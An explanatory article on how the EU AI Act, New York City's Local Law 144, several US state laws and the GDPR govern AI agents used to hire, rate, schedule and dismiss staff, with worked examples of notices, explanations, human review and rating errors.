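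New York has no equivalent to the duty to suspend. Suppose the retailer notices that the agent has advanced 22% of men and 10% of women since a model update. If the retailer has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may put people's fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the vendor and the regulator without undue delay and stop using the agent. The Act sets no numerical threshold for this duty. A gap that large would be hard to ignore, but an employer with a ratio of 0.78 between the two rates could reasonably be unsure whether to shut down its hiring process.

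Employers must report a "serious incident" immediately, first to the vendor and then to the regulator. The term includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the agent appears to qualify. Reporting it would give the regulator evidence against the employer, so some employers will be slow to conclude that discrimination has occurred.

This article gives workers and their representatives a right to be informed, but not to vote on the decision. The retailer must tell its staff that an agent will rate them, and can then start using it. Article 2(11) lets member states and collective agreements give workers stronger rights.

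### Why most private employers escape the fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment describes how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Deployers then send the results to the regulator.

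For employment systems, only public bodies and private companies that provide public services have to do the assessment. A city council that bought the retailer's agent would have to do one, but the retailer wouldn't. Banks and insurers have to assess certain systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance, but not their hiring software. This is an odd result, because being turned down by an agent harms an applicant about as much whether the job was at a library or a bookshop.

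The retailer may still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires it to use the vendor's information for this. This assessment covers some of the same risks as the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, so the amended Act lets a deployer that needs both copy or cross-reference parts of one in the other. But the GDPR assessment doesn't trigger the same routine report to the AI regulator.

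### When an employer becomes the provider

An employer can take on the vendor's whole list of duties without building anything. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens in three situations:

- The employer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system. If the retailer presents the agent to applicants as its own branded "Shop Team Assistant", it may become the provider, though a contract can leave the duties with the vendor.
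- The employer substantially modifies a high-risk system. Moving a cutoff within the range that the vendor planned for shouldn't count. Replacing the vendor's scoring model with one that the retailer trained on its own staff records probably would.
- The employer changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. Setting up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants is the obvious case.

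The original provider is then no longer considered the provider of that system. The amendment still requires it to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It has none of these duties if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

An employer that repurposes a chatbot would therefore need to document, test, assess and register the system without any right to the developer's files. A small firm has almost no chance of doing this properly. The sensible response is to stop recruiters from ranking people with a chatbot, or to buy a product whose vendor accepts the provider's role.

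### An agent built on someone else's model

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says in its published answers to questions that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are sufficient to cover them, although it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The retailer's agent is a high-risk system that contains a general-purpose model, and three companies share the work:

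| Company | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | Has separate duties for general-purpose models, and must help the vendor |
| Vendor of the hiring agent | Provider of the high-risk system |
| Retailer | Deployer, unless Article 25 makes it the provider |

The vendor is responsible for the agent even though it didn't make the underlying model and can't fully inspect it. It can test how the agent treats matched applications, but it can't examine the text that the model learned from. The Act's data rules cover training data if developing the system involves training a model, and otherwise cover only the data used for testing. It is unclear which case applies to a vendor that rents a finished model and writes instructions for it.

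Article 25(4) is supposed to fill the gap by requiring the vendor and the model's developer to have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even when anyone can download them. Read literally, the article requires a vendor that downloads an open model to have a written agreement with a developer that may not know the vendor exists.

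Some vendors also fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on their own data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses when this makes the vendor responsible for a "new" general-purpose model, with a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. A recruitment company that fine-tunes a large model on thousands of résumés will use far less than that, but it still has all the duties that come with the hiring agent.

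### Literacy, transparency, registration and sensitive data

**AI literacy.** Employers used to have to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. They now have to take measures to support its development, but the law says they needn't guarantee any particular level. The Commission had wanted to transfer the duty to itself and national governments. The law firm Lewis Silkin advises employers to document their training without certifying each person. The stricter rule on training people who oversee high-risk systems is still due to take effect in 2027.

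The amendment barely changed the transparency rules. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design conversational systems to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, which covers the retailer's AI interviewer. Providers of older systems had extra time, until 2 December 2026, to start marking AI-generated sound and text.

**Registration.** The Commission proposed to stop requiring vendors to register systems that they claim are exempt from the high-risk rules. Parliament and the member states refused, but they shortened the form, so vendors no longer have to summarize why they consider a system exempt. Regulators can still ask for the reasons, but a job applicant or journalist who looks up the product won't find them.

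**Sensitive data.** Checking whether an agent disadvantages an ethnic group or disabled people requires knowing who belongs to those groups, and the GDPR tightly restricts the use of such data. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to employers and to providers of other systems, and neither has to wait until December 2027 to use it. The use must be "strictly necessary", a condition the Commission had tried to loosen, according to Ius Laboris' *The EU moves to slim down and delay parts of its AI* (2026).

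The retailer would first have to show that anonymous or artificial data wouldn't be enough. It would then have to limit access, keep records and delete the data once it had corrected the bias. It also couldn't give other parties access to the data, which seems to rule out sending applicants' ethnicity to a separate company for a pooled audit of the kind that New York allows. Article 4a permits employers to look for bias but explicitly doesn't require them to.

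### Fines and who imposes them

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fines as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading regulators. The higher figure applies to large companies, and the lower to smaller and mid-sized ones. If the retailer's turnover were €2 billion, it could be fined up to €140 million for breaking the ban on emotion recognition and up to €60 million for most breaches of its duties as an employer. The amendment also added fines for companies that fail to give a provider the help Article 25 requires.

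National regulators will supervise most employers and vendors. The AI Office in Brussels will supervise hiring systems made by the same company as the underlying model, and those that are part of a very large online platform, as LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant would probably be. Employers that only use such a system will still answer to their national regulator.

### The argument over the delay

The European Union explained the delay in the text of the law, saying that the standards were late and so were many of the national authorities that should enforce the rules. Starting on time would have raised costs without making clear to companies what compliance required. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, adds a wider argument about competitiveness, citing Mario Draghi's 2024 report, which found that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European.

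The Commission first proposed starting the rules once standards were ready, with a delay of at most 16 months for employment systems. Lawmakers instead chose a fixed date, the latest the proposal allowed. Companies can now plan, but if the standards are delayed again, either the rules will start without them or lawmakers will have to postpone the rules again. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

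Trade unions and digital-rights groups have criticised the Digital Omnibus as deregulation. Their case is much stronger on the employer's duties than on the vendor's. A vendor can fairly say that it needs a standard before it can prove that its agent is accurate enough, but an employer doesn't need one to tell staff that software will rate them or to give a recruiter the authority to overrule it. Draghi's point doesn't justify delaying the employer's duties either, because a shop's notice to its staff has little to do with whether Europe produces another large technology company. The amendment postponed both sets of duties. At 2,000 applications a year, the retailer will process about 2,700 without them during the 16-month delay, and the exemption for older systems could make that number far larger.

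Anti-discrimination law and the GDPR protect applicants regardless of the AI Act's timetable, and lawmakers rejected some of the Commission's cuts. During the delay, applicants mostly lose prevention, since those laws tend to be used after someone has noticed a harm.

### The EU's rules beside New York's audit

| | EU AI Act | New York City's Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Vendor, with separate duties for the employer | Employer |
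| Who checks the tool | The vendor itself | An independent auditor |
| What they check | Risks, data, accuracy, oversight and bias, with thresholds that the vendor sets | Impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity |
| When | Before sale, after substantial changes, and during use | Every year |
| What the public sees | A database entry, without test results | The ratios and the numbers behind them |
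| After a bad result | Correct the problem; suspend use if there is a risk | No action required |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches | $1,500 per violation, with each day counting separately |
| In force | From 2 December 2027 | Since July 2023 |

An audit that satisfies New York's rules would meet only a small part of the EU's requirements. It doesn't cover age or disability, whether the scores predict performance, or whether anyone can overrule the agent. The EU's paperwork wouldn't satisfy New York's rules, because a vendor could complete it without using an independent auditor or publishing any selection rates. A retailer with shops in both places will need both the audit and the paperwork. It can save some work by having the vendor record selection rates by group from the start, wherever the law allows the vendor to collect the data.

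## Telling people, explaining decisions and giving human review

Tests and audits deal with applicants in groups. An applicant rejected by the retailer's agent wants to know whether software assessed her, why it rejected her, whether its information about her was correct, and whether anyone will review the decision. Six sets of rules give her some of this.

| Rules | Notice before use | Reasons after rejection | Correction of facts | Review by a person |
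|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Yes; a public notice is enough | Yes, within 30 days | Yes, but not of scores | Yes, if "commercially reasonable" |
| Connecticut, SB 5 (from 1 October 2027) | Yes, in two stages | Apparently none | Apparently none | Apparently none |
| Illinois, HB 3773 (since 1 January 2026) | Yes, to "an employee" | No | No | No |
| California privacy rules (from 1 January 2027) | Yes, in detail | On request | Under the general privacy law | An opt-out or an appeal, with an exception for hiring |
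| GDPR (in force) | Yes, for Article 22 decisions | On request, for Article 22 decisions | Yes | Yes, for Article 22 decisions |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No (Article 26 covers notice) | On request | No | No |

### Whether the state laws will stand

Colorado's law offers a rejected applicant more than the other US laws in the table, but the 2024 law it replaced never took effect. From 30 June 2026, that earlier law would have required users of AI systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in court, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. According to the law firm Lowenstein, the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer.

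The governor signed the replacement on 14 May. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination and focuses on notices and individual rights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law too. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date for both Colorado and California.

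Congress has so far not passed a law overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, however, so employers have good reason to plan on the state laws applying.

Early enforcement may be lenient. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's notice and review duties, and his office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", according to Crenshaw (2026) in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber complains that this promise is not binding. Connecticut also leaves enforcement of its notice duties to its attorney general, according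 to the law firm Ogletree. For violations up to the end of 2027, the Connecticut attorney general may give an employer 60 days to fix the problem before suing, according to the business association CBIA in *AI Responsibility and Transparency Act*.

### Notice before use

At this stage, Colorado requires only that the employer give "clear and conspicuous notice" that it uses the technology and say how to find out more. A prominent link beside the retailer's "Apply" button would be enough.

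California asks for much more, and earlier. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the notice must reach people at or before the point when the business collects their data, so the retailer's applicant should see it before she starts typing. It must cover:

- which categories of personal information affect the output;
- what the output is, how the business uses it, and whether it is the only factor;
- what part a person plays in the decision;
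- the rights to opt out and to get information, and the process for people who opt out.

But fewer employers have to give this notice, because California's rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue. They also cover only technology that makes a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The retailer's agent decides without human involvement for the 1,600 people whose files nobody opens. If a recruiter properly read all 2,000 files, California's rules would no longer apply, but Colorado's probably still would.

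Connecticut's notices start on 1 October 2027, according to the law firm Proskauer. CBIA describes an early plain-language disclosure, followed by a more detailed notice before the decision.

Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* makes it a civil rights violation to use AI in recruitment, hiring, discipline or discharge without notifying "an employee". The act defines "employee" to cover people who work for pay, apprentices and applicants for apprenticeships, but doesn't mention ordinary job applicants. Read literally, the act requires the retailer to tell its Chicago staff about the recruitment software, but not the people it is recruiting. The act leaves the timing and method of notice to rules from the state's Department of Human Rights. The legislature is unlikely to have intended to leave out job applicants, so the safe course is to tell both groups.

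A separate Illinois law from 2019 does protect applicants. According to JD Supra, an employer that uses AI in video interviews must tell applicants so beforehand, explain how the AI works and what characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. The retailer's agent interviews by voice alone, so this law may not cover it, although its applicants are in much the same position as those interviewed by video.

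In the EU, Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require employers to tell people about any automated decision that Article 22 covers and to give them meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences.

The retailer could write one notice with California's level of detail and post it everywhere at least ten business days before using the agent, as New York requires. The notice would let a disabled applicant ask for a different format, but it would help most other applicants very little, because someone who needs the job will probably go ahead anyway.

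### Reasons after a rejection

Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a Colorado employer must send "a plain language description" of the decision and the technology's role in it. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the requirement to give reasons comes from rules that the attorney general's office adopted on 19 November 2026. The statute itself does not explicitly require reasons.

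Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) is the first draft of those rules, dated August. The office revised it before adoption, so its details indicate what the state wanted but are not the law. The draft required the employer to give the principal reasons "with specificity", and citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. If a score was a main reason, the employer had to disclose it and identify the data behind it. The employer also had to state any inference it had made, such as an applicant's social class from her address and job history. If it had rejected her because information was missing, it had to say what was missing.

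Under the August draft, an employer was also in breach if it couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons. That standard is hard to meet when an agent's stated reasons may have played no part in the result. The employer also depends on its vendor for information. Colorado's statute requires the vendor to supply what the employer reasonably needs for the disclosure, but the vendor may withhold trade secrets if it says that it is doing so. The retailer should ask for a sample explanation before it signs the contract.

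European law is more developed on what an explanation must contain. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment.

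The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every computing step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not use either. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

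An employer whose recruiters really do make up their own minds can fall outside the ruling, because Article 15(1)(h) covers decisions of the kind in Article 22. Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of that gap. It applies when an employer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person makes the final choice, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because the right depends on the system being high-risk, it is doubtful that anyone could rely on it before the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027.

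### A poor explanation and a good one

Take again the applicant whom the agent rejected after mishearing her answer about weekend work. Many employers would send something like this:

> Thank you for your interest in joining our team. After careful consideration, we have decided to proceed with candidates whose profiles more closely match our requirements. Our process takes account of a range of factors and may include automated tools.

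The retailer could send the same message to all 1,600 people. It gives her nothing to check, and "careful consideration" is untrue, since nobody considered her. A useful letter would be more like this:

> We are not taking your application for sales assistant at our Denver shop any further. An AI agent made this decision on 3 March, and no member of staff has read your application. The agent gave you 57 points out of 100, and store managers see applicants who score 60 or more. The main reason for your score was that the agent recorded, from your phone interview on 2 March, that you cannot work at weekends. With weekend availability, you would have scored 66 and gone through to the store manager. If this is wrong, or if you want a person to look at your application for any other reason, you can ask for a review through the link below. A recruiter who can reverse the decision will listen to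 your interview and reply within five working days. If you ask by 10 March, we will keep an interview place open until she replies. At the same link, you can see and correct the data we used, and find its sources and the software's name, version and maker.

The applicant can see at once that the agent got her availability wrong. The sentence about scoring 66 follows the Court's suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The retailer can produce that sentence by running a counterfactual test a few times, in case the score varies.

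The August draft's own employment example falls short of this. It tells an employee that she missed a promotion because of her "performance evaluation scores for the past 6 years" and her technical assessment. This identifies the data but not which score was too low or what would have been enough.

Crenshaw objects that disclosing scores could help people work out how a model operates and then cheat it. This is a serious concern for fraud detection but seems much weaker for shop jobs, where telling applicants that weekend availability matters would mostly save everyone time. The retailer has a harder problem when the honest explanation would be "if you lived nearer the shop, you would have scored 63". An employer that is unwilling to tell applicants this should stop scoring them on distance.

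### Correcting wrong facts

The Colorado General Assembly lets a rejected applicant correct "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate" personal data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". She can therefore correct the record of her weekend availability but not her score of 57. An agent that writes in prose will make this distinction harder to apply, because "no evidence of weekend availability" could be a fact about the interview or an evaluation of it. The retailer can avoid most such disputes by storing the facts the agent extracts separately from its judgments about them.

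Correcting a record does little for an applicant if the rejection stands. Under the August draft, an employer that reconsiders after a correction must repeat the decision with the right data and send the applicant the result. If the employer got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it, the applicant's word that it is wrong is enough. Under a requirement added in the October draft, an employer that doesn't hold the relevant data must list, within 15 days, every third party that does. Crenshaw calls that unworkable and asks for 45 days and a shorter list. The requirement should be easy to meet for a retailer with one vendor. It may be hard for an employer that buys data from brokers, and that difficulty is some reason to avoid buying broker data.

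Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a broader right to correct inaccurate personal data, whether or not software made the decision. California also has a general right to correct, though Zweifel-Keegan notes that the state's new rules on automated decisions don't mention it.

Speed matters more than the wording of any of these rights. If the retailer rejected the applicant on 1 March and took its full 30 days to explain why, she would get the explanation on 31 March. If she asked for a review that day and the retailer took the 45 days allowed by the August draft, she would get the result on 15 May. Under the draft, employers were to suspend the rejection in the meantime "where possible", but a shop that needs staff for Easter can't wait until May. For a correction to make a difference, the employer has to send its reasons with the rejection.

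### The right to a review

Colorado's statute defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone with the authority to change the decision and training to conduct the review. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, understand the output's limits and main factors, and not "default to the system output". For the misheard applicant, the primary evidence is the recording, so a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of it has not met the definition.

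The employer has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft listed factors such as the harm, whether it can be reversed, the employer's size and the cost of the review, and it required the employer to prove that a review was unreasonable. For severe and irreversible denials of a "basic human need", such as housing, the draft presumed that review was reasonable. A rejected applicant for one shop job would probably not benefit from that presumption.

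The draft also called for a reviewer who had not made the original decision, did not report to the person who had, and was protected from pressure by senior managers. It barred automated tools from assisting in the review. But one of its examples weakened these safeguards. After a shop rejects a customer for a store credit card, the reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low. If the retailer followed that example, its reviewer could end the review after confirming that 57 is less than 60.

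Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, a person subject to a permitted automated decision can obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result, however much the review costs. This does not apply where a specific law authorises the decision and sets its own safeguards.

California requires employers to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. In hiring, an employer needs to offer neither if it uses the technology solely to assess ability to do the job and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This favors employers that have tested their agents, since an employer with no validity evidence can hardly claim that its agent works. The exception probably doesn't cover an agent that also marks people down for living far away.

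### Uber, Ola and the purely symbolic reviewer

The best-known rulings on empty review came on 4 April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. It argued that Article 22 didn't apply because members of its risk team had reviewed the flagged cases. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

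The appeal court did not, finding that the staff's involvement was not much more than "a purely symbolic act" because Uber had not shown that they had any real influence on the outcome, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about the logic behind the decisions. In the Ola case, the court gave drivers access to information about the fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles that the company's software assigned them. It also rejected the companies' attempts to withhold everything by claiming trade secrets.

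The company had to produce the records of what its reviewers did because it was the one that had them. That reasoning is easy to apply to job applicants and in other countries, although the rulings concern drivers who lost work and a Dutch appeal court doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

Colorado's adopted rules take a similar position. As Staney quotes them, a score or ranking is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". If the retailer's recruiter saw the 57, the state presumes that it influenced her decision. The retailer can rebut this with evidence about what else she looked at, how much time she had and whether she had authority to disagree.

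Crenshaw argued against an October version of the presumption, which applied when the software's output matched the outcome. He wrote that a trained reviewer can independently reach the same answer as the software, so the rule confuses correlation with causation and removes the incentive to have people review anything. He is right that a match in a single case doesn't prove the software caused the decision. Whether the presumption is fair across many cases depends on how often reviewers judge independently after seeing a recommendation.

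### Experiments on people who check AI advice

In most experiments, human reviewers don't remain very independent of the AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. The researchers signalled race through names and affinity group memberships, and matched the compared candidates on quality. Across 1,526 screening tasks, they varied whether the AI favoured a racial group and how strongly.

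With no AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. In some conditions, the AI's bias influenced even people who thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the screening increased the selection of candidates who went against racial stereotypes by 13%, which was not nearly enough to cancel the effect of the AI's bias.

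The participants weren't necessarily recruiters, and the candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate. A biased recommendation might influence people less when one candidate is plainly better. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on a recruiter to notice bias, since most of the harm from bias occurs among candidates who are hard to tell apart.

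Professional experience doesn't seem to stop reviewers from following a discriminatory AI. In a 2025 study called *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender but still affected by their own prejudices. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

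Human reviewers can become less careful and less accurate when the AI advising them is better. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each and randomly varied the quality of the AI advice they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically, and assessed applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. Employers should therefore expect their reviewers to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as agents improve.

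The design of the review task also affects how well people catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a labelling task unrelated to hiring. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Many review forms also make disagreeing more work than agreeing, because they ask for a written reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the software. Colorado's August draft avoided this by requiring a written justification whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output.

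These results support Colorado's presumption. They also suggest that an employer might rebut it by having the recruiter read the application and record her own view before she sees the score. The system's log would then show whether the score changed her mind.

### What review costs

If a recruiter spent five minutes on each of the retailer's rejections, the work would take

1,600 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 133 hours a year,

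or a little over three working weeks. At $30 an hour, that is about $4,000. A retailer with shops in several states would have difficulty calling this commercially unreasonable. For an employer with a million applications and the same rejection rate, the figure is about 67,000 hours, the work of more than 30 full-time recruiters, and the argument becomes serious.

Five minutes is enough to read an application form but not to listen to a 20-minute interview. Colorado and the GDPR require review only when someone asks, which allows more time for each case. If one in ten rejected applicants asked and each review took half an hour, the retailer would need 80 hours in total.

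Relying on requests misses people who received the poor letter, because they don't know they have something to contest. Without waiting for requests, the retailer could also check 200 files just below the cutoff and 100 chosen at random from the rest, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. The random files matter because an agent that mishears "yes" as "no" can push a good applicant far below the cutoff.

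### Signs of empty review

A reviewer who almost never overrides the agent is the most obvious warning. In the earlier example of an agent that loses a few good applicants at each of four steps, 56 of the 1,600 rejected people would have done the job well, or 3.5%. Someone who reviewed 200 random rejections and recognised every mistake would expect to reverse about seven. The chance of finding none would be

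0.965²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0008,

or less than one in a thousand. Even a reviewer who recognised only half the mistakes would have no overrides about 3% of the time. Among people who asked for a review, the error rate should be higher still, since someone who knows that the agent misheard her is more likely to ask.

An auditor, regulator or applicant's lawyer could look for other signs in the employer's records:

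- Reviewers finish files faster than anyone could read them, or approve them in batches.
- They see the agent's score and summary but can't open the application or play the recording.
- They need a manager's permission to disagree with the agent but not to agree with it.
- Their written reasons repeat the agent's wording.
- They are the people who made the original decision, or report to them.
- The shop has usually filled the job before the review begins.

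A high override rate doesn't prove that the review is good, because a recruiter can replace the agent's errors with her own. The retailer should compare overrides by sex and race, as it does the agent's selections, and follow up on the people whom reviewers reinstated. It can also test reviewers by adding 20 files with known mistakes to the queue and counting how many each reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches only two is adding little. One of these files might list an applicant as refusing to work weekends when she clearly offered to in her interview.

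## Using agents to monitor, rate, schedule and dismiss staff

An employee works under the retailer's agent every day, while a job applicant usually deals with it only once. The employee's rating in one month can decide which shifts she gets in the next, so errors can compound. A manager who looks only at the latest rating will have trouble seeing where they began.

### How a record becomes a warning

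Most monitoring starts with records that a business would keep anyway. The retailer's tills log each sale and its time clock logs each arrival. A delivery company's app logs location, a call centre's phone system transcribes conversations, and office software can count keystrokes. An agent turns such records into a decision in stages:

| Stage | In the retailer's shops | What a manager can do |
|---|---|---|
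| Collecting | Tills record sales; the clock records arrivals | Ask head office to stop collecting what the shop doesn't need |
| Labelling | A missed clock-in becomes an "unexplained absence" | Add the explanation |
| Measuring | Sales divided by hours | Very little, since the vendor or head office sets the formula |
| Rating | A monthly score out of 100, with a written summary | Check the records behind it and change it |
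| Acting | A draft rota, a warning or a recommended dismissal | Approve, change or refuse it |

Managers mostly see the last two stages, but many errors enter at the second and third. A language model can make these errors harder to spot. "Attendance has been unreliable" sounds like a firsthand observation, but it may rest on a single missed clock-in. If the retailer lets the agent publish the rota without approval, the manager first gets a chance to step in when an employee complains.

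### How one missing entry cuts a worker's shifts

Suppose a sales assistant has 16 five-hour shifts in March. Her son falls ill before one of them, and her manager agrees by text that she can stay home but forgets to enter this in the system. She works the other 75 hours and sells $9,000 of goods.

The agent bases half of her rating on sales per hour, measured against a target of $150. Attendance makes up 30% and customer surveys 20%. An unexplained absence takes 20 points off the attendance score. The agent also divides her sales by the 80 hours on the rota rather than the 75 she worked, so the same absence counts against her twice.

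| | March, with the absence explained | March, as the agent recorded it | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales per hour | $120 | $112.50 | $90 |
| Sales score (50%) | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| Attendance score (30%) | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Customer score (20%) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Rating | 82 | 73.5 | 72 |

Staff rated 75 or above choose their shifts first. She should have been one of them, but with 73.5 she chooses last and gets 12 shifts in April instead of 16. At $18 an hour, that costs her

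4 shifts × 5 hours × $18 = $360.

The remaining shifts are quiet weekday mornings, when she can make only $90 an hour in sales. She turns up to every shift, but her rating still falls to 72. After her rating has been below 75 for two months, the agent drafts a warning for "sustained underperformance".

If the manager finds the text message in May and corrects the March record, the March rating rises to 82 but April's stays at 72. The retailer would have to trace the effects of the wrong entry, withdraw the warning and decide whether to pay the employee for the lost shifts. It could have avoided April's fall by comparing her with colleagues who worked the same mornings. An easier fix would be for the system to message both her and her manager on the day of a missed clock-in, and treat the absence as unknown until one of them answers.

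People who look after children or sick relatives have more last-minute absences, so a system that loses the explanations will harm them more, even though nobody in this example set out to treat parents badly. Because most of these caregivers are women, the result could be a disparate impact by sex.

### What the measures leave out

Another flaw in the sales figure is that it credits whoever was at the till, not the colleague who spent 20 minutes helping the customer choose. Almost every measure of this sort is a proxy, chosen because software can count it. Keystrokes measure typing, which is only part of most office jobs, and a short call may mean that the worker solved the problem quickly or that she got rid of the caller.

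Nicolle Pillion answers patients' calls at the US health company Kaiser Permanente. She told Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, that because she has a hoarse voice, she had struggled with software that scored her empathy. Her account doesn't establish how often this happens, but it illustrates how a proxy can turn a physical trait into a performance problem. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work probably rules out software that judges empathy from the sound of a voice.

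Pauses in activity cause similar problems. An unused scanner or keyboard looks the same whether its user is wasting time, using the toilet, moving a heavy box or showing a new colleague what to do. A longer idle-time threshold reduces false alarms but doesn't distinguish between these cases.

A cashier with diabetes might have permission for two extra ten-minute breaks in an eight-hour shift, or about 4% of the shift. If she works as fast as her colleagues and the agent counts items per scheduled hour, she will score about 4% lower than they do every month. US employers generally have to make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff, but here the agent penalises her for using the adjustment the retailer made. The retailer can fix this by subtracting the extra breaks from her hours before calculating any scores, which requires giving the agent data on the extra minutes but not on her diabetes.

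The retailer can check for these problems before it acts on any rating. For everyone who took approved leave or had an adjustment, it could recalculate last year's ratings without those hours and count how many people cross the cutoff of 75.

### Performance reviews written by language models

Researchers have studied language models much less as reviewers of staff than as reviewers of résumés. In an early informal test in 2023, Kieran Snyder, a co-founder of the HR software company Textio, asked ChatGPT to write feedback for invented employees. ChatGPT referred to a "bubbly" receptionist as a woman and an unusually strong construction worker as a man, though the prompts gave no gender. The model is long out of date and Textio sells a competing product, so the test is more useful for deciding what to check than as evidence about current agents.

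The résumé experiments are a more useful guide, because scoring a file of sales figures and manager's notes is much the same task for the model as scoring a résumé. The same unstable scores and unreliable explanations are likely. A performance review should be easier to check than an application in one respect, because the employer holds the underlying records. A manager can ask for the date and source of each claim and delete any claim that has neither.

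The retailer can also give the agent the same month's records several times under a man's name and several times under a woman's, then compare the ratings and the wording. The wording matters because next year's agent may read this year's review. The phrase "struggled with attendance" could still affect how it rates the sales assistant, long after everyone has forgotten the text message.

### How common algorithmic management is

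The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). It asked whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of software, from tools that set work schedules to tools that punish poor performance. These are the shares of managers who said yes, from the summary *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*:

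| Purpose of the software | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instructing workers | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring workers | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluating workers | About 90% | 35% | 11% |

The definition is broad enough to include a simple rota program, and many of the tools use no AI. The figures are good evidence that software now does much of the supervision, but they don't show how many firms use agents. Tools that sanction workers were less common than tools that reward them (14% against 23% across all the countries).

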